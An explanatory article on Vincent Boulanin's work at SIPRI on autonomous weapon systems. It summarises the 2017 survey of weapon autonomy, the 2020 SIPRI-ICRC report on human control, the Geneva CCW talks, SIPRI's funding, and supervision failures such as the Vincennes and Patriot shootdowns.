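# Vincent Boulanin and SIPRI's research on autonomy in weapon systems

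## Who is Vincent Boulanin, and why does SIPRI study autonomy in weapons?

Vincent Boulanin is a political scientist who studies the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and how states might govern them. He directs the Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). His best-known work concerns autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) surveys what existing weapons could do by themselves. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) examines what people must do to keep such weapons under control. SIPRI produced the second report with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works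 to protect victims of war. Both reports are mainly for the diplomats who have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014.

Boulanin came to the subject by studying the arms industry. He received his doctorate in October 2014 from the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris. His dissertation examined how European arms makers expanded from defence into security, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Vincent Boulanin*. That training shows in the 2017 survey, which has a chapter on where innovations in autonomy come from and who funds them. He joined SIPRI in 2014, and by 2017 he was the principal investigator of its study of autonomy in weapons. He has since briefed the UN Security Council and spoken several times before the experts' group in Geneva, according to SIPRI's profile, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*. In 2024 he became an expert member of the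 Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

### What an autonomous weapon is

The Phalanx gun, a warship's last defence against incoming missiles, is a simple case. As Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it, a radar detects an object in the air, and the control software checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is within a preset band, which the crew can adjust by hand. The gun fires only if the object meets all three conditions. Specialists call the set of sensor readings that triggers a weapon a target profile. A commander switches the system on, watches it work and can stop it, but nobody selects the individual missile.

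This arrangement is called having a human "on the loop". With a human "in the loop", someone must approve each attack, and with the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. Air defences can usually run with a human either in or on the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen assumed that last-ditch guns like Phalanx normally run with a human on the loop, because a missile leaves too little time for someone to approve each attack.

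Boulanin and colleagues are concerned about the time between when a user switches a weapon on and when it fires. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so the user does not know exactly what it will strike, or where, or when. This uncertainty matters little on the open sea, where hardly anything except a missile flies at a warship at missile speed. It would matter much more with a weapon that searched for vehicles in a town.

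Governments have never agreed on which weapons count as "autonomous weapons". The American definition of 2012 covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, which includes Phalanx. The British definition of 2017 required a machine that understands "higher-level" intent and chooses its own course of action, which excludes Phalanx and probably every other weapon of the time. A treaty using the American definition might cover automatic air defences, which at least 89 countries owned by 2017, while one using the British definition would have had almost nothing to regulate.

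The ICRC's definition is based on two tasks, selecting a target and applying force to it, which it calls the critical functions. Boulanin and Verbruggen used a related functional approach, considering which of a weapon's tasks are autonomous rather than whether the weapon as a whole is. An aircraft that navigates by itself raises few of the concerns raised by one that chooses its own targets, and giving both the same label would hide that difference.

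### The law of war and the talks in Geneva

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others, and no state in the talks disputes this. Three of its rules come up constantly:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. Other civilians and civilian objects are off limits.
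- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the civilian harm to expect from it is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan and carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be disproportionate.

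These duties belong to people, and a weapon cannot fulfil them. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon therefore has to judge targets that nobody has yet seen. A house full of enemy soldiers is a lawful target, but it may not be once they have left.

The debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its member states took up the issue of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, in 2013. They held three years of informal expert meetings and then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The group works by consensus, so a few governments can block a result that the others want.

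When the GGE opened, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using LAWS. By the Campaign's own count, 19 states agreed. Most of the other states had said at earlier meetings that they were not ready to discuss a ban because they were still trying to understand what autonomy in weapons would mean. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report that support has since grown for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, though states still disagree about which weapons should fall into each category.

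### Why SIPRI took up the question, and who paid

SIPRI wrote its 2017 survey for those undecided states. Boulanin and Verbruggen wanted to help delegates understand the technology and give them real examples, so that the debate over human control could start from weapons that armies had used and misused. In SIPRI's press release for the GGE's first meeting, Boulanin argued that autonomy would change how people interact with weapons but never completely replace humans, and that the talks should focus on its effect on human control. His claim that autonomy would never completely replace humans is a forecast that a survey of existing weapons could not establish.

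SIPRI was founded in 1966 following a decision by the Swedish parliament. It reports a staff of about 100 and operates under statutes that the Swedish government adopted. Its researchers rely on open sources, so outsiders can check much of what they write. This reliance also limits their research on weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen, for example, found too little public information to compare the rules under which different forces let their air defences fire automatically. They also drew on background interviews with experts, which readers cannot check.

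The Swedish state supplies a large part of SIPRI's money, but no longer most of it. SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) puts the parliamentary core grant at SEK 28.4 million, a quarter of that year's income of SEK 112.6 million. The grant was the same in 2019, according to SIPRI's funding list for that year, so inflation has reduced its real value. The foreign ministry's separate strategic grant fell from SEK 32.5 million in 2022 to 15 million in 2024, a decline that SIPRI's *Annual report 2024* (2025) links to growing pressure on the institute's finances. The government then authorised an extra SEK 14 million for 2025, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025). External project funding now makes up 70 per cent of SIPRI's income, and in 2024 the institute set up a department to help its researchers find more.

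The outside donors for SIPRI's work on autonomous weapons have mostly been foreign ministries. The German, Dutch, Swedish and Swiss ministries paid for the 2017 survey, and all but the German ministry paid for the 2020 report. All four countries take part in the Geneva talks, and some have had a prominent role there. Switzerland proposed a working definition of autonomous weapons in 2016, which Boulanin and Verbruggen then had to describe alongside competing definitions. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, as chair of the GGE, introduced the draft text that the group has worked on since 2024. These ministries have a stake in the negotiations, and an institute that depends on project grants has a reason to ask questions that its donors find useful.

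Both reports state that the views in them are the authors' alone, and the 2020 report adds that they are not the official views of SIPRI, the ICRC or the funders. Both also name the experts who reviewed the drafts, three in 2017 and five in 2020. Three of the five had attended the June 2019 workshop in Stockholm from which the second report grew, so the review was not entirely independent. Disclaimers and expert review protect a report's answers better than they protect its choice of questions. Neither report campaigns for or against a general ban, and an outsider cannot tell how much of that restraint comes from scholarly caution and how much from a wish to stay useful to every delegation. None of this is evidence that a ministry shaped any finding.

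### From weapons to AI at large

Maaike Verbruggen, who had a master's degree in peace and conflict studies from Oslo, joined the mapping study as a research assistant in April 2016. Two working papers came out that December. One was a primer on what autonomy is, and the other, *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), covers where the technology comes from. By April 2017 she and Boulanin had compiled a dataset of the functions of 381 military systems, armed and unarmed. Verbruggen left for a doctorate in Brussels the month the study's report appeared.

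SIPRI then turned to nuclear weapons. Between May 2019 and April 2020 it published three volumes on how AI might affect strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. Boulanin was responsible for the volume on Europe and North America, Lora Saalman for the one on East Asia, and Petr Topychkanov for the one on South Asia. The three published a concluding report with two colleagues in June 2020. Others have done most of this work since, according to SIPRI's publication list. In 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer wrote about the risk of nuclear escalation, and Fei Su and colleagues wrote about how states might govern the use of AI around nuclear weapons.

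The group working on legal questions has changed less. Netta Goussac, a former ICRC legal adviser, co-wrote the 2020 report on human control. She and Laura Bruun then joined Boulanin to study what the law of war already requires. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021) was written to help states form their own views on the legal limits and on the role humans must play. In 2023 Bruun, Marta Bo and Goussac continued this work without Boulanin, examining what IHL permits, prohibits and requires. Bruun wrote about the two-tier approach in 2024, and in August 2025 she and Bo published a report on bias in military AI. Representatives of the ICRC, governments, Palantir and OpenAI had attended SIPRI's workshop on that topic in February.

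Alexander Blanchard, whose background is in political theory and the ethics of war, works on the control of autonomy and on how organisations govern AI. He and Bruun compared autonomous weapons with decision support systems, software that helps people choose targets but does not attack them. He and Goussac wrote on multilateral policy in September 2025. Goussac and Boulanin published a report in February 2026 on how armed forces should buy AI. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence* page lists Blanchard and Goussac as senior researchers in the programme, and Bruun and Palayer as researchers.

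Boulanin has moved some distance from weapons. He is now concerned that civilian AI may endanger peace. In SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (November 2025), he, Palayer and Charles Ovink sort the dangers by how they arise. Some come from misuse. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, a fake recording spread in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In Ukraine, DJI's drones are used for military purposes on a massive scale, although the company opposes any such use. Other dangers are accidental, such as chatbots filling the internet with errors until people stop trusting official information in a crisis. The third kind is structural, meaning harm to society at large that follows from the spread of AI without anyone intending it.

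They favour responsible innovation, in which developers look for such risks and reduce them before releasing a product. Over three years, they had gathered views in seven public-policy dialogues, six closed meetings with companies, and a series of workshops and roundtables for students and professors. Smaller firms commonly told them that possible military or criminal uses were rarely a top priority. The report concludes that the industry could not be left to govern itself and that governments had to set minimum standards. Such meetings are good evidence of what companies worry about, but weaker support for the report's more hopeful claim that systematic use of responsible innovation could prevent or lessen most of the risks. The European Union funded the project, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was SIPRI's partner.

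The newest strand of research concerns agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. SIPRI warned in an essay that large numbers of these agents working together could have unpredictable results for international security. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which Spain hosted on 4 and 5 February 2026, Boulanin discussed whether such agents pose a fundamentally new problem. SIPRI reports that Blanchard also presented a toolkit there, developed with the University of Southern Denmark, for keeping human agency in the use of force. In June 2026 all three senior members of the programme spoke in Geneva at the first informal UN exchanges on military AI. Goussac spoke about procurement and Blanchard about industry. According to SIPRI, Boulanin spoke about how the misuse of AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

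## What did the 2017 survey of existing weapons find, and has it held up?

Conn (2016) reports in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* that during the first three years of the Geneva talks, delegates usually gave the same two or three examples of autonomous weapons, such as Israel's Harpy. Boulanin and Verbruggen spent a year collecting more. Their 381 systems came from 12 countries that SIPRI counted among the largest arms producers: the United States, Britain, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China. Of these systems, 175 carried weapons, 195 did not, and the researchers could not tell for the other 11. They included unarmed robots partly because somebody might arm them later.

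The SIPRI researchers took their information from trade guides, company websites, newspapers, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos. They looked for three independent sources for each system but often couldn't find them, so they graded how reliable each entry was. In the appendix, one asterisk marks conflicting information, as with Russia's Afghanit tank-protection system, and two mark a lack of sources. The grades are useful, but they can't rule out that three articles about a system all relied on the same sales brochure.

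SIPRI did not intend the dataset to be complete. It leaves out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, because mapping them would have required a separate study. It also leaves out loitering munitions, which are expendable drones that circle over an area and dive onto a target, if they can stay airborne for 30 minutes or less. The totals therefore describe SIPRI's sample and cannot be used to work out what share of the world's weapons is autonomous.

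### Why SIPRI looked at functions

People commonly rate a machine's autonomy either by how much a person is involved, which gives the labels in, on and out of the loop, or by how sophisticated the machine is. On the second scale, an "automatic" machine follows a fixed procedure, an "autonomous" one chooses between courses of action to reach a goal, and an "automated" one falls somewhere in between. The two scales can rate the same machine very differently. A landmine works with nobody in the loop, yet it follows a single rule, which is to explode if the weight on it falls within a certain range. A surveillance drone may plan its own route but have no means of hurting anyone.

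Boulanin and Verbruggen preferred their functional approach for two reasons. First, experts disagree on where "automated" ends and "autonomous" begins, and that boundary has proved hard to measure in practice. Second, the human role differs between functions of the same weapon and can change during a mission.

A drawback of this approach is that almost every modern military machine counts as autonomous in some respect. Of the 336 systems in the dataset that could move, 277 could steer themselves in some way, and most of those with autonomous navigation only followed a list of coordinates. The approach also doesn't settle how much autonomy is too much. But it helps diplomats ask governments and manufacturers better questions about which task a machine performs and who supervises it.

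### How a weapon recognises a target

Every autonomous function involves sensing, deciding and acting. Sensors collect data and software interprets them, a control system picks an action, and motors, fins or guns carry it out. The simplest control systems follow if-then rules, as in a landmine. More elaborate ones use a model of the world to compare the likely results of different actions. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of Meteor, a European air-to-air missile. Once a person has assigned it a target, the missile calculates the quickest and most energy-efficient route.

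In Meteor the sophistication goes into the flying. Weapons that find their own targets generally did so by much cruder means. Their automatic target recognition (ATR) software had worked on the same principle since the 1970s:

1. Before the mission, people store signatures of the targets they want the weapon to find. A tank's signature is often its shape and height, a missile's its speed or radio emissions, and a submarine's its sound.
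2. The software compares what the sensors pick up with this library. The reading either matches or it does not.
3. If several objects match, the software ranks them by rules that people fixed in advance.

The software cannot add a signature to its library after launch. It applies the legal rule of distinction very roughly, by ignoring whatever is not in the library. But a match with "tank" does not show whether the crew is trying to surrender or whether a bus full of civilians has stopped alongside. ATR worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but false detections rose sharply in bad weather or among clutter, so it is far better suited to use at sea or in the air than in a town.

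### What the numbers show

Of the 381 systems, 154 had some autonomy in targeting. They divide as follows:

- 50 used ATR as a decision aid, and a person decided whether to attack.
- 49 could attack without anyone's direct involvement.
- 31 used ATR as a decision aid, but open sources did not settle whether they could also attack by themselves. Most of these were air defences.
- 24 were unarmed or, in one case, of unknown status. They found targets for somebody else.

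The tables in the survey's appendix list 49 designs as capable of autonomous attack. These matter most to the Geneva debate, but many of them never reached an army.

| Type | Designs listed | In service in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence systems | 19 | 17 |
| Active protection systems for vehicles | 17 | 7 |
| Loitering munitions | 9 | 4 |
| Robotic sentry guns | 3 | 2 |
| Combat drones | 1 | 0 |

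About 30 weapons capable of autonomous attack were in use, and four-fifths of those shot at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft. The count may be slightly too high, because the tables include all three sentry guns, but Boulanin and Verbruggen write elsewhere that two of them reportedly could only alert an operator, who then took over.

### From air defences to the Harpy

Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. By 2017, at least 89 countries owned automatic air defences, and 63 of them had deployed more than one type. Radars and computers have improved since the Mark 56, but later systems such as Phalanx use the same method. Crews using these systems have shot down an airliner and friendly aircraft, but few governments object to the systems themselves.

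Active protection systems do the same job for tanks. They have to be autonomous because no crew member could approve or veto a shot in time, though the crew can switch the system off. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, it can stop one fired from within 10 metres. Many of these systems use explosives to destroy the incoming round, which endangers people nearby. This danger was one reason why the United States, which pioneered the technology, had not fielded it by 2017.

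Sentry guns were the only weapons in the survey that used automatic target recognition (ATR) to find people. They detected heat and movement, and could not tell a soldier from a civilian. South Korea's Super aEgis II could reportedly lock onto a person 3 kilometres away in daylight. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to warn and shoot people without an operator, but added modes with a human in or on the loop after prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM told reporters that every customer had set the gun to require a person's command.

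The Harpy is the clearest example of a weapon that searches for its own targets. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where decoy drones and radar-seeking missiles had worked well against air defences. Before launch, its crew sets the area in which it may attack. The Harpy flies there by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, then switches on a seeker that detects radar signals. When it finds a suitable radar, it dives and explodes. If it cannot find its preferred kind of target, it is supposed to move on to secondary ones. The original model has no mode that lets a person approve the attack.

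Radars make convenient targets for such a weapon because their signals reveal where they are. But the weapon may have to wait for a signal. According to the dataset, the original Harpy can loiter for two hours and the newer Harpy NG for nine. Even if a crew checked before launch that the area held no civilians, that check becomes less reliable the longer the weapon stays in the air.

The only loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves were Israel's Harpy, Harpy NG, Harop and Orbiter 1K. All but the Harpy also have a mode that keeps a human in the loop. Azerbaijan reportedly used that mode in April 2016, when its Harops struck six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh. One target was a bus carrying volunteers, which a radar seeker could not have found. Britain, Germany and the United States had started developing similar weapons but cancelled them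 because of cost, technical trouble and unease about autonomous targeting. The US Air Force reportedly did not want a weapon it could not control at all times.

Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded from this that loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to choose and attack targets autonomously, which became one of their main findings. Their own text describes an exception, Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile already in service that can be given a search area instead of a specific target. It searches that area for armoured vehicles, rejects anything that resembles a car or a bus, and attacks without further approval. The finding holds only if guided missiles are excluded, and SIPRI had left them out for lack of time.

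### What was pushing autonomy forward, and what held it back

Armed forces wanted autonomy mainly to act faster, to keep going on dull or dangerous missions, and to operate where an enemy blocks communications. It might also let them coordinate swarms of cheap drones. They also wanted to save money, and a US Air Force study estimated that letting one pilot control several drones could cut the personnel needed by half or more. Yet Boulanin and Verbruggen found no declared arms race. Of the 11 countries whose strategy papers they reviewed, only the United States had officially made autonomy central to its military plans, and it described the aim as machines that assist people.

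The obstacles were partly technical. Software could handle only situations its programmers had foreseen, an enemy could fool it, and existing test methods could certify only low levels of autonomy. Many soldiers also distrusted autonomous systems, and some saw them as a threat to their profession. International law restricted autonomous targeting, campaigners opposed it, and defence budgets were limited.

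In the survey's chapter on innovation, the two researchers concluded that civilian companies led the field. Google alone held about 60 billion dollars in cash, enough to buy any of the big arms manufacturers. Arms firms still mattered, because machines must meet higher demands on a battlefield than in a warehouse, and because many civilian firms had little interest in military contracts. The researchers also warned that almost all the hardware for an autonomous robot could be bought openly, so terrorists could build crude weapons.

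### Two other surveys

Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, had compiled a dataset the year before, after the ICRC asked for more information on weapons already in use. As Conn describes it, Roff coded 284 systems for about 20 capabilities and combined these into three indices: whether a weapon can move by itself, whether it can identify targets, and whether it can set goals and make plans. Most "smart" weapons scored high on moving and identifying targets, but few, if any, could set goals or plan. Because Roff chose the weapons differently, her results lend some support to SIPRI's judgement that the autonomy of deployed weapons was rudimentary.

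The totals cannot be compared. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, Roff counted homing missiles as a form of autonomy, whereas SIPRI omitted most guided munitions and referred readers to Roff's data for them. Roff drew on the five largest arms exporters, listed as Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. The list did not include Israel, which made all four of the loitering munitions that SIPRI identified as fully autonomous.

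PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published its own survey in the same month as SIPRI. *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017) described a selection of weapons to illustrate what PAX saw as a slippery slope towards less human control. A hand-picked selection can show that such weapons exist, but it is weak evidence of a trend. SIPRI's count is also weak evidence of a trend, because it records a single moment.

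The two surveys describe the Harop differently. Slijper says it has a "man-in-the-loop", because an operator can call off an attack, while SIPRI lists it among the weapons that can attack alone. Both descriptions are accurate, because the Harop has both modes. They conflict only if the whole weapon must have one label, which SIPRI's approach was meant to avoid. Slijper also warned that manufacturers call products "autonomous" or "automated" as it suits them and advertise weapons that may never enter service. This affects every survey that relies on open sources, including SIPRI's.

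### What has changed since 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen were especially cautious about machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing all its rules by hand. They reported that its use in weapons was still experimental, and thought it unlikely to reach deployed systems in the near future unless engineers solved some of the problems of verifying it. They had good reason to be cautious, since pictures of military targets were scarce and often classified. Nobody could be sure how a trained network would react to something unlike its training data, and researchers had already caused one network to mistake a lion for a library by altering the picture in ways no person could see. Software that went on learning after deployment would be even harder to certify.

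The war in Ukraine has overtaken this forecast. By 2025 both sides were using small attack drones with machine vision. A pilot picks a target on a screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone to it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Some of this software only follows a patch of the image, but some uses neural networks trained to recognise vehicles. Verification was still a problem, but armies that were losing drones to jamming had a strong reason to field the software anyway. SIPRI had already listed this reason for autonomy, the ability to operate where communications fail.

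In SIPRI's terms, these drones track a target and make the final approach autonomously. The pilot still selects the target, so they are not the kind of autonomous weapons being debated in Geneva. It is much harder to establish how often drones also choose what to attack. Researchers at Royal Holloway and the University of Southern Denmark compiled the *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), which covers 24 models. They could record the features that manufacturers and defence ministries described, but could not claim to know whether armed forces had used those features. PAX's *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* states more confidently that a new generation of weapons with more autonomy is being deployed. It relies on ten examples chosen for their variety, so it provides little evidence of how common such weapons are.

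Some of the survey's account of AI is out of date. In 2017 a computer could transcribe a spoken sentence but not work out what the conversation was about, which language models now do routinely. But those models usually run on large computers, and Boulanin and Verbruggen rightly pointed out that a small drone can carry little computing power. Their legal point also still holds despite better recognition, because identifying a tank correctly every time does not settle whether destroying it is worth the harm to the people nearby.

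They also forecast that small weapons would lead the adoption of autonomy in the short term because these are cheap and easy to obtain, and this has happened in Ukraine. The finding about civilian industry has held up too, as the military use of DJI's civilian drones there shows.

SIPRI does not appear to have updated the count. Boulanin and Verbruggen announced that the dataset would go online in November 2017, but SIPRI's page for the survey mentions neither the dataset nor a later edition, even though the page has since been revised to give Boulanin's current title. A new survey would also need new rules, because the 2017 minimum flight time of 30 minutes would exclude many of the small attack drones in Ukraine.

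## What does human control of an autonomous weapon require in practice?

By 2019 the states in the Geneva talks had agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can hold a machine to account, but they had not settled how much control that responsibility requires. Many of them liked the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think its "constructive ambiguity" made dialogue easier, but an officer deciding whether to launch a weapon needs something more definite.

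SIPRI and the ICRC tried to work out what human control requires in practice in their 2020 report. The report grew out of a Stockholm workshop where 29 experts worked through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, varying the surroundings, the weapon's sensors and its target profile. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, so Boulanin and colleagues asked what the user would have to do to compensate.

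### What the law expects of the user

An autonomous weapon acts on measurements, but some legal judgements can't be made by measurement alone. To decide whether an attack is proportionate, someone must weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Software can help estimate how many people a blast would hurt, but a person still has to decide whether that is too many.

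The facts behind the judgement also change. A warship is always a military objective, but a bridge is one only while destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Programmers choose the target profile in advance, the user launches the weapon later, and the weapon strikes later still, so it matters when an attack legally begins. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins when the user switches the weapon on, because from then on anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger. On their reading, the user's judgement must remain correct throughout the search, which makes long searches harder to justify. Another view is that the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target.

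The law also prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, and limiting effects requires foreseeing them. Even software with fixed rules can produce unexpected results, because the results depend on what the weapon encounters. Software that keeps learning after launch is even harder to predict.

### Ethical and military reasons

Some of the ethical arguments concern results, above all whether autonomous weapons would put civilians at more or less risk. If a machine would hit fewer bystanders than a person in some situation, these arguments would count in favour of the machine rather than human control.

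Other arguments concern the decision itself, and hold that a person must decide to use force against a particular target, for reasons that they can explain and others can contest. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Geneva meeting in 2016 that letting machines decide when to attack people reduces those people to objects. A soldier can also spare someone whom the law allows him to kill. Engineers could program a weapon to hold fire at the sight of a white flag, but it could not show mercy, as a soldier can, for reasons that nobody had foreseen.

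Taken strictly, this argument would rule out almost every autonomous weapon, except perhaps those that shoot at missiles, drones and other targets with nobody inside. Boulanin and colleagues do not go that far, but they consider the objection strongest when the targets are people. The ICRC later called for prohibitions.

Commanders have their own reasons for wanting control. They need weapons that serve their plans without harming their own troops, and a weapon may fail at both if an enemy can fool its software. Military experts said at the Geneva talks that armed forces see no use for a weapon that nobody controls. But armies in Ukraine have fielded drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, which shows that this preference has limits.

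### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues group the possible measures by what the user controls.

- **The weapon's parameters.** Designers and users can restrict the types of target, the search area, the length of the search and the size of the warhead. They can also make the weapon return or destroy itself if something goes wrong.
- **The environment.** Users can keep the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians away with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
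- **Human-machine interaction.** A person can watch the weapon at work and stop it. If someone must approve each attack, the authors classify the weapon as remote-controlled. They add that an operator who merely rubber-stamps the computer's choices has an autonomous weapon in disguise.

Users will need all three kinds of control in nearly every situation, though the mix will vary. Relying mainly on one kind can leave civilians at risk, as it did with landmines. Nobody can supervise a buried mine, so armies relied on fences and warning signs. These protected civilians so poorly that a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

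Under the report's test, a mix is good enough if the user has reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate, and exercises judgement and intent in each attack. Under the second requirement, a user cannot launch a highly reliable weapon and leave the remaining decisions to it. But the test doesn't define how much certainty is reasonable, so two conscientious commanders could apply it to the same attack and disagree.

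### The same weapon in two places

A loitering munition such as Israel's Harop can search with a radar seeker or with cameras. Its user might send it against air defence radars in an uninhabited area one day and against military vehicles in a town the next.

| Control | Radars in empty country | Vehicles in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon's parameters | Carry most of the weight: the seeker responds only to certain military radars, within a set area and time | Help only a little: soldiers and civilians may drive similar vehicles |
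| Environment | Carries much of the rest: the user checks that the area is empty and can expect it to stay so for a short time | Fails: nobody can keep civilians out of the streets |
| Human-machine interaction | Serves as a backup | Carries most of the weight: a person watches the video and approves or stops each attack |

In the empty country, the user might be reasonably certain at launch. Boulanin and colleagues accept that supervision may be unnecessary in a few such cases, when the target is an object and the other controls are strong. Supervision would always be necessary against people, who may surrender or be wounded at any moment. The radar is a more complicated target than it looks because it may have a crew.

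In the town, the user cannot have that certainty at launch, so has to keep watching. Armed forces already seem to make a similar distinction. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that users apparently reserved the fully autonomous mode of such weapons for attacks on air defences, and preferred to keep a person in the loop when attacking armoured vehicles. That person could call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

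This arrangement depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The user can program the weapon to abandon its mission if the link fails. That would protect the town, but it would also defeat one of the main military purposes of autonomy, which is to let a weapon operate without a link. The report's framework shows this conflict but cannot resolve it.

### Why supervision fails

People are bad at supervising machines. Their attention drifts when nothing happens, and they watch a machine less closely the more reliable they think it is. Boulanin and colleagues describe several ways supervision fails. Some operators trust a machine too much and accept its information without checking it, while others trust it too little and ignore or override correct information. Others lose track of the situation and cannot catch up when they suddenly have to intervene, a problem that contributed to the crash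 of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Operators may also come to feel that the machine is responsible for what happens and that they are not.

The best-known case of misread information is Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew took it for a fighter descending to attack. Four minutes after the plane appeared on the radar, the captain decided to fire.

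SIPRI's two reports explain this differently. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen pointed to stress and to the officers' preconception that they were facing a fighter, and warned that poor training or a complicated display can make supervision a source of error. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues used the case as an example of too little trust in a machine. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, question that label and blame the complexity of working with such a system. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number without the captain noticing and had given the old number to a navy plane landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft.

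That detail favours the earlier explanation, because a crew can misread a machine without distrusting it. The two explanations differ partly in wording, since the 2020 definition of under-trust also covers confusing displays. But a crew that distrusts a good system needs to rely on it more, while a confusing display needs to be redesigned. The US Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis display.

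People who want more automation can also cite this accident. A writer on The Cove, an Australian Army website, suggests that Aegis might have classified the airliner as friendly if the crew had used its automatic mode. That is speculation, and the captain of another ship, the frigate USS Sides, judged correctly with the same radar data and no Aegis system. He held his fire because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

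During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system trusted it when it was wrong. In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the software had classified as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet had not answered an electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before the software fired. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. There was no missile at the predicted location, and the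 interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 instead. The two incidents killed three aircrew.

Boulanin and colleagues attribute both losses to operators who could not regain awareness in time, while Bode and Watts stress excessive trust. Excessive trust explains the Tornado loss better, and lost awareness explains the F-18 loss better. Commanders had just added a human check before the F-18 loss, which makes that case more troubling for anyone who hopes such a check will solve the problem.

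Hawley, a US Army psychologist whose involvement with Patriot went back more than 35 years, was not surprised by either loss. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in a much more crowded sky, where objects were easier to confuse. He had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, but the Army later cut its crews' training and experience. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

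The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, though by 2017 it had not lengthened their training much. Hawley doubts that even good training would be enough, and says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Civilian aviation gives his doubts some support. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the design of a display can lead even highly trained pilots to rely too much on automation.

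Boulanin and colleagues recommend continual training, displays that keep operators mentally involved and more than one supervisor. For the number of supervisors, they cite a rule by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Nh is the number of people needed, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the total number of payloads on them. The extra person is a safety officer. Two vehicles with one payload each therefore need 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 people, and twenty drones with one payload each would need 41. Armed forces that want autonomy to save on staff or fly large swarms will dislike this requirement. The rule also doesn't account for speed, and extra people can't help if the weapon fires before any of them can react.

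### Could better technology replace the user's control?

The experts in Stockholm disagreed about whether these limits are temporary. Some argued that engineers could one day build weapons that cope with changing surroundings and difficult judgements, so users would have less to do during an attack. Others argued that the law limits autonomy because it requires people to make those judgements, however good the machine is.

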